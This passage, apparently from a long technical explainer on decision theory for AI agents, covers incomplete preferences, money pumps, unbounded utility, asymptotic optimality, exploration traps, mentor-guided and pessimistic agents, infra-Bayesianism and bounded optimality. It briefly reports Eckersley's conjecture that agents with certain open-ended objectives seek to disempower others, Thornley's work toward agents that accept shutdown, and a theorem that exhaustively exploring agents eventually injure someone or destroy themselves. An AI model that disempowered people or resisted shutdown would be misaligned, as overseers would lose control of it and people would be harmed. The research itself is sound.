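He predicts that pressure against exploitation will push AGI closer to maximising expected utility, mostly in common situations and in those where exploitation is a real danger. This seems right, and it weakens any safety argument that assumes perfect consistency. Designers could still impose the axioms, but they would then need their own reason for each one.

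### Agents that leave some comparisons open

Critics dispute completeness more than any other axiom. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (2023) reviews the theorems commonly cited to show that an agent must either maximise expected utility or pursue a dominated strategy, and finds that none of them proves this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem assumes completeness and isn't about dominated strategies. Wald's complete class theorem is about them, but it also assumes completeness.

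An agent can have incomplete preferences even though it always has to choose something, because it can lack a preference between two options without being indifferent between them. Somebody who is indifferent between two pots of \$10 will choose whichever one we add a dollar to. But somebody who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and a lost wedding album may still be unable to choose when the egg comes with a dollar. Thornley calls this second kind of case a preferential gap.

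An agent that prefers one policy to another only when the first dominates the second often has no preference between two policies, even after one is slightly improved. For example, if P1 earns 9 in environment A and 1 in B, while P2 earns 6 in both, the agent prefers neither. Adding 0.1 to both of P1's values doesn't change this. Wentworth and Lorell use a pizza example in *Why Not Subagents?* to show why no utility function fits such preferences. Suppose somebody prefers pepperoni to mushroom but has no preference between anchovy and either of them. If "no preference" meant equal utility, all three pizzas would have the same utility, which contradicts the preference for pepperoni.

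In the money pump against gaps, the agent swaps the egg for the album and then the album for the egg minus a dollar, which leaves it a dollar worse off. Its preferences permit both trades but don't require either, so Thornley proposes that the agent never choose an option worse than one it has already turned down. Under this rule, the agent may still swap the egg for the album, but it will then refuse to swap the album for the egg minus a dollar.

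Thornley proves that this rule never makes an agent act against its preferences if the agent knows the offers in advance, reasons backwards, and has transitive strict preferences. Suppose the agent has turned down X and must now choose between Y and Z, and the rule forbids Y because Y is worse than X. The rule would make the agent act against its preferences only if it preferred Y to Z. But then, by transitivity, Z would also be worse than X, and an agent with foresight wouldn't have given up X for a choice between two worse options.

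One critic replied in the comments with a small theorem of the kind Thornley had said didn't exist. Suppose an agent has a price for every move from one state of the world to another, and would pay \$3 to go from state 1 to state 2 and \$2 to go from 2 to 3. If it would also go from 3 back to 1 for free, it loses \$5 on every round. To avoid being money-pumped, the agent must demand payment for the last move. The critic acknowledged that giving the agent a price for every move already assumes completeness. Thornley answered that the theorem rules out only cycles, and the critic accepted this. They still disagreed about whether earlier writers had made a mistake or had just left out an assumption when they put the mathematics into words. Bales suspects that the money pump for completeness works as a prediction about AGI behaviour, but he doesn't argue for this.

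*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) develops a more general rule, based on one in Bradley's *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015). At each step, the agent considers the plans that its preferences still permit and rules out any that ranked below another of them at an earlier step. It may pick any plan that remains. The article proves that such an agent avoids sure losses, even under uncertainty. This matters because Thornley hopes to use preferential gaps to design an agent that lets people shut it down, and the idea would be much less attractive if the gaps made the agent incompetent.

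The rule might still fill in the gaps in the agent's preferences as the agent makes choices, until it behaves like an ordinary maximiser. The article responds to this worry with the example of a mule that can't compare hay with water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it could just as well have set off towards the water. A commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objects that the gaps then disappear at the first step.

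The table of policies shows that each side is partly right. If the agent with gaps picks P1, it behaves from then on the same as a maximiser with a weight of at least 5/8 on environment A. But no maximiser with fixed weights could pick P1 over P2 on one occasion and, on another, pick P2 over a version of P1 with 0.1 added to both values, as the agent with gaps might.

Agents with gaps in their preferences also need a further rule for gambles. Suppose the agent can choose between two tickets whose prizes depend on a coin toss. The first gives the egg plus a dollar on heads and the album plus a dollar on tails. The second gives the album on heads and the egg on tails. The first ticket offers the same chances of better prizes, which is a reason to prefer it. Yet however the coin lands, the agent doesn't consider the second ticket's prize worse than the first's. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete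 Preferences* argues that the agent should prefer the first ticket. An expected-utility maximiser never faces this conflict.

### Any behaviour maximises something

Suppose an agent pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to swap the carrot for an apple. Bales notes that the agent may want a banana at time 1, a carrot at time 2 and an apple at time 3. In that case it paid three pennies for exactly what it wanted, even though it looks like the victim of a money pump.

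The same trick works for any policy $\pi$ that doesn't randomise. Define a utility function over whole histories:

$$u(h) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if every action in } h \text{ is the one } \pi \text{ prescribes} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Policy $\pi$ then scores 1 in every environment, so it is Bayes-optimal for every prior. This holds even if $\pi$ is the policy of a robot that throws away the medicine it should deliver. The dogmatic prior could make almost any policy optimal through the choice of beliefs, and the choice of goal does the same here.

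Gustafsson responds that we may treat two outcomes as distinct only if it is rational to care about the difference, and he argues that it isn't rational to care whether one could have kept A for free. This restores some content to the axioms, but only by adding a judgement about which concerns are reasonable. Bales would instead look for evidence about which utility functions AGI is likely to have, for example by studying current training methods or by assuming that simple functions are more likely. Once we know that an agent gets one unit of utility for every game of chess won, anywhere and at any time, we can predict a lot about it. He also wonders whether our predictions would then come mostly from that knowledge, with the mathematics of expected utility adding little.

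A proof that an agent maximises *some* expected utility therefore does not rule out any policy, whereas a proof about a particular utility function and prior can rule out nearly all of them, if both were chosen before anyone looked at the agent's behaviour. Researchers who test whether a language model has consistent preferences must also decide in advance which outcomes count as the same.

### Risk and infinite averages

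Even when an agent's goal is fixed, the average does not reflect how far apart the possible results are. Bales describes a coin bet that wins £10 on heads and loses £4 on tails, for an average gain of £3. An agent that maximises expected money is indifferent between this bet, £3 in cash, and a coin bet that wins £10,003 or loses £9,997.

Expected utility theory allows for caution about money by making each additional pound worth less than the last. We can treat the policies' rewards the same way. Suppose P7 earns 10 in environment A and 2 in B. With equal weights it averages 6, the same as P2. If utility is the square root of reward, P2 scores 2.45 and P7 about 2.29. But the theory doesn't require designers to take the square root. If they use the original rewards, a Bayes-optimal agent will treat P2 and P7 as equally good. An agent that dislikes spread in the utilities themselves violates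 independence, so Gustafsson's pump applies to it.

Sometimes there is no average to maximise. Suppose that for every $n$ there is an environment with probability $2^{-n}$ that yields a utility of $2^n$. Each of these adds 1 to the expected utility, and the total is infinite. de Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility For Universal AI*, proved that an agent with very broad beliefs can't avoid this, under three conditions:

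1. The agent gives every computable environment a positive probability.
2. A program can calculate a positive lower bound for each of these probabilities from the environment's description.
3. Utility depends on what the agent perceives and is "computably unbounded" from above. In other words, a program can find finite sequences of perceptions that guarantee utility above any given level.

If utility is unbounded from above, every policy's expected utility is either infinite or undefined. If utility is unbounded from below instead, the expected utility is either minus infinity or undefined. The proof of the first case uses the fact that some short programs output numbers that outgrow any computable function of the program's length. The probabilities can't shrink fast enough to compensate, so infinitely many environments each add at least 1 to the expected utility.

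AIXI avoids the problem because its rewards are bounded and discounted, which limits their total. Designers who replace the rewards with their own utility function need that function to be bounded too, even if it measures something with no obvious maximum, such as the number of lives saved.

An agent can also have no best policy even when every policy has a finite expected value. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, by Cole Wyeth and Marcus Hutter, gives the example of an agent that can press a button once and earns $1 - 1/t$, with no discounting, if it does so in cycle $t$. Pressing in cycle 100 earns 0.99, and pressing one cycle later always earns slightly more, but never pressing earns nothing. The paper rules out such cases by requiring utility to be continuous, which means roughly that events in the very distant future can make only a tiny difference to it.

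### Objections to a single objective

Eckersley, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019), argues that systems making high-stakes decisions about people shouldn't rank all outcomes on one scale. His evidence comes from population ethics, which compares groups of different sizes and levels of welfare. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius proved that several plausible principles can't all be true. In one of his theorems there are four, and numbers make the conflict easier to see:

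1. A population of 1,000 people with excellent lives (welfare 100) is at least as good as any population, however large, whose lives are barely worth living.
2. If we raise the 1,000 to 101 and add a huge number of people at welfare 1, the result is no worse, since everybody who was already there gains and the new lives are worth living.
3. If enough people are at 1, giving everyone 2 instead is at least as good, because it is more equal.
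4. Giving everyone 3 is better still.

Steps 2 to 4 imply that the huge population at 3 is better than the original 1,000, but step 1 implies that it is not. Any complete and transitive ranking must therefore violate at least one principle.

Eckersley considers it irresponsible to build a system that drops one of the four principles while people disagree so deeply about which to drop. He would rather leave some comparisons open, as Thornley's agent does. But he proves that at least two of the four steps in the cycle must then be left open, because if three were definite, transitivity would settle the fourth. Alternatively, the system could assign probabilities to different rankings. Each ranking violates at least one of the principles, so the four probabilities of violation add up to at least 1, and at least one of them is 25% or more. For a cycle of $n+1$ steps, at least one probability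 is $1/(n+1)$ or more.

The theorems show that no ranking can satisfy every principle, but it doesn't follow that having a single ranking is a mistake. Someone who rejects the first principle after careful thought can consistently maximise one objective. A system that is unsure which ranking to use could also maximise their average, if it had a common scale for comparing them. If a comparison is left open, the system still needs a way to decide what to do. Eckersley suggests asking a human, choosing at random, or doing nothing, but concedes that none of these is ideal.

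He also conjectures, without proof, that powerful agents whose objectives are certain and open-ended will almost always try to disempower others, and that agents with uncertain objectives won't unless the others threaten a wide range of goals.

### Hypotheses that stop predicting

Wyeth and Hutter consider AIXI, an agent whose beliefs don't determine an ordinary expected value. Some of AIXI's hypotheses are programs that predict for a while and then produce nothing more, and no algorithm can filter them all out. AIXI's probabilities for what comes next may therefore add up to less than one. Researchers often interpret the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument for this interpretation, and suggest that the missing probability could equally represent total ignorance about what happens next.

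On the second reading, the agent has a whole set of probability distributions, $\mathcal{C}$, one for each way of filling in the missing part. The paper evaluates a policy by the worst of them, using a formula called the Choquet integral:

$$\min_{p \in \mathcal{C}} \; \mathbb{E}_p[u]$$

Their "perilous" environment shows that the choice of reading matters. Action 1 always earns a reward of 1. Action 2 earns 2, but each time it has a 50% chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. The reward in cycle $t$ has weight $2^{-t}$. If the end means death and no further reward, always taking action 1 is worth 1 and always taking action 2 is worth 2/3, so the safe policy is better.

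Now suppose that the end means ignorance, and that the only possible rewards are 1 and 2. The worst that can happen after the predictions stop is a reward of 1 in every later cycle. Always taking action 2 is then worth

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} 2^{-t}\left(2^{-t}\cdot 2 + (1-2^{-t})\cdot 1\right) = \tfrac43$$

and the risky policy wins. A rule that assumes the worst turns out to be the bolder one here, because the worst outcome on its list is better than death. If 0 is also a possible reward, the value falls back to 2/3.

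Maximising the Choquet value remains close to maximising expected utility. Wyeth and Hutter show that the Choquet value equals an ordinary expectation in which the end of the predictions counts as an outcome, with the same utility as the worst possible continuation. They also acknowledge that ignorance alone doesn't justify pessimism, and that a well-motivated redistribution of the missing probability might be better.

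## Guarantees for agents that have to learn

A robot with a dogmatic prior can be Bayes-optimal and still never leave its dock, because whether a policy is Bayes-optimal depends on the weights the agent started with. To avoid this dependence, researchers compare the agent with the best policy for the environment it is actually in. No learner can match that policy from the first cycle, since it doesn't yet know which environment it is in, but researchers can ask whether it eventually catches up and how much reward it loses along the way.

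### Catching up and falling behind

Write $V_\mu^*(h_{<t})$ for the highest value that any policy can still achieve in the true environment $\mu$ after the history $h_{<t}$. Hutter's term for a policy that catches up in every environment of the class is **self-optimising**:

$$V_\mu^{\pi}(h_{<t}) \to V_\mu^*(h_{<t}) \quad \text{as } t \to \infty, \ \text{ for every } \mu \in \mathcal{M}$$

Leike points out that Hutter's theorem about such policies caused a lot of confusion because it was unclear whose actions produce the history. This matters because a Bayes-optimal agent may learn everything it needs from a history produced by a very curious agent, but far less from one it has to produce itself.

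Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, settled the matter by requiring that the policy succeed on the history it produces itself. A policy is **strongly asymptotically optimal** if, in every environment of the class, the gap to the optimum disappears with probability one:

$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\left[V_\mu^*(h_{<t}) - V_\mu^\pi(h_{<t})\right] = 0$$

It is **weakly asymptotically optimal** if the average gap disappears:

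$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\frac1t\sum_{k=1}^{t}\left[V_\mu^*(h_{<k}) - V_\mu^\pi(h_{<k})\right] = 0$$

A weakly optimal agent may go on making serious mistakes for ever, provided that they take up a shrinking share of its time.

**Regret** is the total reward that the agent has lost since the start, without discounting, by comparison with the best policy for the true environment:

$$R_m(\pi,\mu) = \max_{\tilde\pi}\, G_m(\tilde\pi,\mu) - G_m(\pi,\mu)$$

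Here $G_m(\pi,\mu)$ is the sum of rewards that policy $\pi$ earns on average in the first $m$ cycles in environment $\mu$.

An agent that has to learn cannot avoid some regret, so the usual aim is sublinear regret, where the loss per cycle, $R_m/m$, goes to zero. With $k$ slot machines and $m$ pulls, for example, worst-case regret must grow at least in proportion to $\sqrt{km}$. If the constant of proportionality is one, an agent with ten machines loses about 316 units of reward over 10,000 pulls, or 0.03 per pull, and about 3,162 over a million pulls, or 0.003 per pull.

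Low regret doesn't imply strong asymptotic optimality. Suppose one machine always gives a reward of 1 and a second always gives 0, and the agent pulls the second only in cycles 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. After a million cycles it has lost a total reward of 20. But each time it is about to pull the second machine, its value is at least $1-\gamma$ below the optimum, and this happens infinitely often.

### Two doors

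The reverse gap is much wider. In the earlier pair of environments, the two directions are like doors, one leading to a reward of 1 forever and the other to hell. The good door is the left one in environment 1 and the right one in environment 2.

| First action | Regret in environment 1 | Regret in environment 2 | Average reward per cycle with weights 0.9 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0 | $m$ | 0.9 |
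| Right | $m$ | 0 | 0.1 |

Choosing at random doesn't help much, because an agent that goes left with probability $p$ has an expected regret of $(1-p)m$ in environment 1 and $pm$ in environment 2, and one of these is at least $m/2$. Learning doesn't help either, because the agent can only find out which environment it is in by taking the action that decides its whole future. So no policy has sublinear regret in both environments, and therefore none has sublinear regret in every environment of a larger class that contains them.

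An agent with a prior can still rank the choices. If it gives environment 1 a weight of 0.9, going left has an average regret of $0.1m$ and going right has $0.9m$. Whether it should rely on this ranking depends on where the 0.9 came from. If it came from watching what happened to people who went through the doors, the agent should clearly go left.

An agent can choose either door in either environment and still be asymptotically optimal. Every policy earns 0 behind the bad door, so an agent there already achieves the best value available to it. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge that an agent that walks into hell counts as optimal by their definitions, and think this is probably unavoidable for agents that learn in environments with traps. The criterion measures how well the agent does from wherever it has ended up, and doesn't count the value it lost by going there.

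### How much exploration learning takes

Laurent Orseau proved in 2010 that AIXI lacks even the weak form, for every prior over all computable environments. He attributes this to the "good enough effect", in which the agent at some point judges its current behaviour good enough and stops exploring because exploration would lose more reward than it is likely to gain. If the environment later changes in a way that only exploration would reveal, the agent never detects the change.

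*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) works through a small case. Action 0 always gives a reward of 0.5. Action 1 either gives 0 until some unknown cycle and 1 from then on, or gives 0 forever. The agent assigns a weight of one half to "0 forever" and spreads the other half over the possible starting cycles, with less weight on later ones. With $\gamma = 0.9$, trying action 1 immediately is worth 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. But suppose the agent tries action 1 in cycle 100 and gets 0. Its weight on "0 forever" is now 102/103, and another attempt is worth at most about 0.455, so it never tries action 1 again. If the rewards start in cycle 1,000, the agent will get 0.5 per cycle from then on when it could have had 1.

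To avoid this, an agent must keep exploring forever, and for long stretches at a time. Lattimore and Hutter use this to show that no deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in the class of all computable environments, if the discounting is computable. Suppose "up" always gives a reward of 0.5, "down" gives 0, and $\gamma = 0.9$. Starting a run of three downs lowers the agent's value by about 0.14, so an agent whose value converges to 0.5 must eventually stop making such runs. In another environment, identical until that point, three downs in a row afterwards unlock a reward of 1 forever. Unlocking it would be worth 0.73, but the agent never presses down three times in a row after that point, so it never discovers the reward.

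They claim this for all agents in their abstract, but they define policies as deterministic, and the proof needs that restriction. An agent that explores with probability $1/t$ in cycle $t$ does so about 14 times in its first million cycles and about 14 more times by cycle $10^{12}$. It never stops exploring, although its probability of exploring in a given cycle goes to zero.

*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) uses this loophole to build an agent called Inq, which is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments as long as it doesn't plan further and further ahead as it ages. Inq considers "expeditions" of every length. The more it expects to learn from an expedition, the more likely it is to take the next step. It decides again at random before every step, so completing a ten-step expedition takes ten separate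 decisions in its favour. If Inq instead committed itself to long expeditions, its value would drop sharply each time it set out.

Inq measures learning by how far an observation shifts its weights. If the history $h$ grows into $h'$, the information gain in bits is

$$\sum_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}} w(\nu \mid h')\,\log_2\frac{w(\nu \mid h')}{w(\nu \mid h)}$$

In the coin game, seeing two heads raised the weight on "loaded" from 0.5 to about 0.76, a gain of 0.21 bits of information. An agent whose prior has finite entropy can gain only a finite number of bits on average, so a policy that explores in proportion to what it expects to learn will explore less and less.

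An older agent, Tor Lattimore's BayesExp, applies the same measure with a threshold. It normally acts like AIXI, but when the information it could expect to gain exceeds the threshold, it ignores reward and explores for a whole effective horizon, the stretch of future cycles that carries nearly all of the discounted weight. BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal if this horizon grows more slowly than the agent's age. Some kinds of discounting, however, make the horizon grow in proportion to the agent's age. If a reward in cycle $k$ has weight $1/(k(k+1))$, half of the remaining weight in cycle $t$ lies beyond cycle $2t$. Each exploration phase then takes up a fixed share of the agent's life, and no deterministic policy is even weakly asymptotically optimal.

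**Thompson sampling** explores without calculating information at all. The agent draws one environment at random according to its current weights, acts for one effective horizon as if that environment were the true one, and then draws again. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, proved that the expected gap disappears:

$$\mathbb{E}_\mu^{\pi}\left[V_\mu^*(h_{<t}) - V_\mu^{\pi}(h_{<t})\right] \to 0$$

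Roughly, an environment that predicts too much reward loses weight when the agent acts on it and earns less than predicted. One that predicts too little may keep its weight for a while, but the true environment always keeps some weight too, so the agent eventually draws something close to it and earns more than the low prediction. Thompson sampling lacks the strong form because the agent sticks with each draw for a whole horizon, even when it would do better to abandon it.

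This exploration lowers expected reward. Leike describes a choice between slot machines where one machine is known to pay slightly less than the maximum. Suppose there are 101 machines. The first pays 0.999, one of the others pays 1, and the rest pay nothing. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and equal weights on the hundred possibilities, a Bayes-optimal agent stays with the first machine and, over 100 pulls, loses 0.1 compared with always playing the best machine. Thompson sampling tries about 50 other machines before it finds the best one, so it loses about 50. Its total reward overtakes the Bayes-optimal agent's only after some 50,000 pulls. Even with its guarantee, Thompson sampling is the wrong choice for an agent that will be replaced before then.

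None of the asymptotic guarantees restricts what the agent does in any finite period, so an agent could waste its first billion cycles and still satisfy them. Regret bounds are better in this respect. Leike and colleagues show that Thompson sampling has sublinear regret if the discounting is fairly regular and the environment is *recoverable*. An environment is recoverable if the harm done by following even the worst policy until cycle $t$, and the best one from then on, goes to zero as $t$ grows. With a fixed $\gamma$, this is a very strong assumption, because the agent's horizon stays the same length and the agent must therefore be able to recover faster and faster. The assumption also excludes the example of the two doors.

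### The price of trying everything

A robot that has never driven down the stairs can't be certain that there isn't something wonderful at the bottom. If it has driven down a thousand times and broken a wheel each time, it still can't be certain about the next attempt. Cohen and colleagues turned this observation into a theorem. They make two assumptions:

- The agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in the class of all computable environments.
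- The true environment contains no "heaven", meaning that the agent's value never gets arbitrarily close to the maximum of 1.

Then for any event $E$, with probability one, either $E$ happens or it becomes inaccessible. "Inaccessible" means that from some time on, the agent never gets a recognisable opportunity to bring $E$ about with more than a negligible probability. If $E$ is the agent's own destruction, the agent will either be destroyed or lose the ability to destroy itself. The 2020 paper calls an agent that has lost this ability "incapacitated", because an agent in the physical world that can't find any way to destroy itself can't do much else.

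The proof runs as follows.

1. Suppose the agent keeps getting the opportunity to try something, but tries it only finitely often.
2. Some computable environment behaves exactly like the true one until the next attempt, and then pays the maximum reward for ever.
3. The agent never makes that attempt, so it can't tell the two environments apart. In the one with the hidden reward, it stays well below the optimum for ever, which contradicts asymptotic optimality.
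4. The agent therefore tries everything infinitely often, including things that might destroy it. If each attempt destroys it with probability at least $\varepsilon$, its chance of surviving $n$ attempts is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which goes to zero.

With an $\varepsilon$ of one in a thousand, the chance of surviving 10,000 attempts is about 0.005%. A slightly weaker version of the theorem holds for weakly optimal agents, in which $E$ either happens or stops being regularly accessible. The agents that researchers have proposed, Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling, try everything even without the "no heaven" assumption.

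$E$ can be anything, including "the robot injures somebody", so an agent that must find out what every action does will also find out what happens when it injures somebody.

The 2020 paper includes one author's memory of wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, though it bothered him that he might be missing out for the rest of his life. A strongly asymptotically optimal agent in his place would have jumped. The example makes AIXI's tendency to stop exploring look sensible, and the paper makes the same point.

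Like the property it applies to, the theorem concerns the limit, so we can't use it to predict when the disaster will happen. An agent that explores with probability $1/t$ might run for longer than anybody cares about before it tries the stairs. The theorem also assumes that the agent can't rule out any computable environment beforehand. If its designers give it a narrower class of environments, in which stairs never lead to eternal reward, it has no reason to keep testing them, but the designers then have to be right about the stairs and everything else they ruled out.

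### Advisers and pessimists

People mostly avoid traps because others have told them where they are. In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Vanessa Kosoy gives an agent similar help by letting it hand any decision to an adviser, who chooses from the same actions. She proves a regret bound that holds even if the environment contains traps, though no such bound is possible for an agent on its own. In the example of the two doors, an agent with a reliable adviser lets the adviser choose and has no regret in either environment.

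The bound applies to a finite list of possible environments, each with finitely many states that the agent can fully observe. It also requires that the adviser never enter a trap and always have some chance of picking the best action. According to Cohen and colleagues' summary of the method, the agent takes an action in a state only if it has seen the adviser take it there.

That rule is useless in a world where the agent never sees the same state twice, so the 2020 paper proposes another agent, Mentee, for general computable environments. Mentee maximises expected reward according to its own beliefs, and explores by letting a mentor act in its place. It defers to the mentor more often when it expects to learn more about the environment and the mentor's behaviour. In the limit, Mentee does at least as well as the mentor and stops asking for help. The mentor need not be an expert. In a small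 simulated environment with a trap and a weak mentor, Mentee did better than both the mentor and the asymptotically optimal agents.

A supervisor could instead veto dangerous actions as they come up, which would disturb a competent agent less. Cohen and colleagues prefer this where it works, but doubt that it always would. A long, unfamiliar sequence of actions may be dangerous without anyone recognising it, whereas a human mentor would probably never carry out such a sequence.

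The same argument reveals a weakness in Mentee. Mentee leaves all deliberate exploring to its mentor, but otherwise it does whatever it believes is best, which may be something no mentor has ever done. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) deals with this by making the agent judge each policy by the worst of the environments it still finds plausible. If the agent is pessimistic enough, it avoids causing unprecedented events with a probability as close to one as its designers like, and nobody has to define which events are bad. It also still does at least as well as its mentor.

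A guarantee against unprecedented events is attractive because it doesn't depend on a definition of "bad", and most such definitions have gaps. But the guarantee doesn't distinguish harmful events from good inventions, most of which are also unprecedented. It also doesn't cover harms that have happened before, or events above a chosen level of complexity. The algorithm is practical only for very simple sets of environments.

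### Bayesian regret

Since no policy has low regret in every environment once traps are possible, one can settle for low regret on average. **Bayesian regret** is regret averaged over the class with the prior as weights:

$$\sum_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}} w_\nu\, R_m(\pi,\nu)$$

The reward of the best policy for each environment doesn't depend on what the agent does. Minimising Bayesian regret over $m$ cycles is therefore the same as maximising the average total reward over those cycles, which is expected-value maximisation without discounting. Regret is easier to interpret because it compares the agent with the best policy for each environment. An average reward of 0.6 per cycle could be excellent or terrible, but a Bayesian regret near zero means the agent does nearly as well as if it had known the environment from the beginning.

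Kosoy argues that any reasonable reinforcement learning algorithm must have Bayesian regret that vanishes in the limit for some natural prior. She thinks this holds even for deep reinforcement learning, which trains large neural networks and contains no explicit prior, although nobody yet knows the right prior or how fast the regret shrinks. As partial evidence, she cites a proof that three-layer networks can learn anything that a similar but smoother network can express. If she is right, theorems about Bayesian agents would have some bearing on systems very different from AIXI.

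The prior in this claim has to be "natural" because every policy would pass if any prior were allowed. For example, a robot that never leaves its dock has no regret under a prior that assigns probability 1 to the dock being the best place to be. Researchers have not found a satisfactory definition of a natural universal machine, and a natural prior may be just as hard to define. Still, learning algorithms that succeed on many different problems suggest that natural priors exist, even if we can't write one down.

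Traps also limit the claim. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1 at the two doors, the lowest possible Bayesian regret is $0.1m$, so the loss per cycle stays at 0.1 however long the agent lives. For this loss to vanish, the prior must give no weight to traps of this kind, or the agent must have someone to ask. Kosoy's work on advisers is meant to address this problem.

### When no hypothesis is the whole truth

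All these results assume that the class contains the true environment. This can't be literally true for a real agent, because the world is far bigger than the agent's memory. Kosoy and Alex Appel developed **infra-Bayesianism** to get guarantees from hypotheses that describe part of the world and make no prediction about the rest.

Such a hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, like the one Wyeth and Hutter use for AIXI's missing probability, and the agent again judges its options by the worst case in the set. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) uses *credal sets*, which are closed and convex. Convexity means that a set containing two distributions also contains every mixture of them.

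Suppose the agent knows only that the probability of rain is between 0.3 and 0.6. It will pay at most \$30 for a ticket that pays \$100 if it rains, and at most \$40 for one that pays \$100 if it doesn't. An agent with a single probability would value the two tickets at \$100 in total, whatever that probability was, so the \$30 difference is due to this agent's uncertainty about the probability.

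A hypothesis can leave a great deal open. In one family of hypotheses from *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025), each hypothesis recommends one action in each situation and predicts only what happens if the agent takes it. The prediction is a lower bound on the reward $r$ plus a score $f$ for the next state $s'$:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[f(s') + r\right] \ge c$$

The hypothesis allows any outcome for every other action. For example, "If you go out to clean, you will earn at least 0.6 on average" can be true in a world that the agent could never model completely.

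The notion of regret has to change too. The agent no longer competes with the best policy for the true environment, but with the reward that the true hypothesis guarantees. For a choice between slot machines, where $\kappa_a$ is the true credal set for machine $a$, the regret after $m$ pulls is

$$m\,\max_a \min_{p\in\kappa_a}\mathbb{E}_p[r] \;-\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{m} r_t\right]$$

Suppose machine A pays between 0.4 and 0.8 on average, in a pattern that the hypothesis doesn't describe, and machine B pays 0.5. The best guaranteed reward is 0.5, from B. If A pays 0.8 in every round, an agent that always pulls B has no regret in this sense, even though its ordinary regret is 0.3 per pull. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) describes this target as easier than competing with the best hypothesis in hindsight. In return, the environment may adversarially select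 any distribution that the true credal set allows, and the agent has to learn that set.

The work moved from slot-machine problems in 2024 to problems with changing states in 2025. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) implements the theory in agents for small, finite problems. These agents attach a number, called an offset, to each probability distribution in a hypothesis and add it to the expected reward. In the general theory, offsets record what was at stake in situations that didn't happen, so that a plan that was best before an observation is still best after it. The agents' better worst-case performance is to be expected, because they optimise for the worst case.

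Infra-Bayesian guarantees weaken the assumption that the truth is in the agent's hypothesis class but don't remove it. A hypothesis can be incomplete, but at least one must be correct about what it does describe. If a slot machine sometimes pays less than its credal set allows, the guarantee fails. Designers can reduce this risk by using hypotheses that allow more environments, but this lowers the guaranteed reward. A hypothesis that allows every computable environment must be true if the world is computable, but it includes the environment that always gives 0 reward. The worst case is then 0 whatever the agent does, so every policy is equally good by that measure.

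## The best program for a given machine

In the general reinforcement learning model, the environment does not change between an observation and the agent's next action, however long the agent takes to choose it. Even the regret bounds for learning agents therefore ignore computation time. A real robot that spends a minute calculating how best to catch a falling cup will be too late to catch it.

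A proof about the policy with the highest expected value can be correct even if no machine could follow that policy. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, illustrate this with a personal computer that plays chess under tournament rules. Someone could write a program that searches every line of play to the end and then makes the best move, but it would lose every game on time. The policy with the highest expected score makes good moves before the clock runs out, and no program for that computer produces it.

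### Correct but late

Russell and Subramanian call an agent perfectly rational if it maximises expected utility at every instant, where "do nothing yet" counts as an action. They call an agent *calculatively rational* if it eventually arrives at what would have been the right choice when it started thinking. AI researchers had mostly studied this weaker property. A calculatively rational chess program finds the right move but may take $10^{50}$ times too long.

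An agent could remedy this by choosing its computations as carefully as its actions, but that choice also takes time and is often harder than the original decision. Russell and Subramanian call this approach metalevel rationality, and the statistician I. J. Good proposed a version of it in 1971. For each decision, the agent finds the best combination of a computation and the action that the computation selects. A chess program would have to pick the few lines of search that reveal the best move before its time is up, and it can hardly know which lines those are without searching.

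Their own solution starts from the fact that designers don't pick an agent's actions or its computations one by one. They write a program, and the program generates both for the rest of the agent's life. An agent is **bounded-optimal** if it runs the program with the highest expected value among all the programs its machine can run. Write $\mathcal{L}$ for that set of programs and $V_\nu^{\ell}$ for the value in environment $\nu$ of the policy that the machine follows when it runs program $\ell$, including every instant it spends doing nothing because it is still calculating. The bounded-optimal program is then

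$$\ell^* = \arg\max_{\ell \in \mathcal{L}} \; \sum_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}} w_\nu V_\nu^{\ell}$$

Bounded optimality differs from Bayes-optimality only in the set of alternatives it compares. The short proof connecting expected-value maximisation to Pareto optimality therefore still applies, and if every weight is positive, a bounded-optimal program is Pareto optimal among the programs the machine can run.

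The converse can fail even for a finite class. In the table of five policies, P5 lost to a coin flip between P2 and P3. A machine with enough memory for either of those policies but not for both can't run the mixture, so P5 may be Pareto optimal for that machine although no prior makes it the best program. (The designers could still flip the coin themselves before installing anything.)

### Three procedures and a clock

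Consider an agent that has three procedures for making a decision. The slower ones give better answers, and every second of delay costs 0.05.

| Procedure | Running time | Quality | Net value | Net value on a machine ten times faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 0.1 s | 0.60 | 0.595 | 0.5995 |
| Middle | 1 s | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.795 |
| Slow | 10 s | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.90 |

An agent that considers only the quality of the answer picks the slow procedure, which has the lowest net value of the three. On the original machine, the middle procedure is best. Running all three in turn would take 11.1 seconds and yield only 0.395. Russell and Subramanian prove that when each second of delay lowers the value by a fixed amount, no sequence of procedures beats the single procedure for which quality minus the loss from delay is highest.

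The example also shows what is wrong with metalevel rationality. If the agent spends four seconds working out that the middle procedure is best, it gets 0.55, less than it would get by always using the quick one. If a designer does the same calculation beforehand, the agent loses no time.

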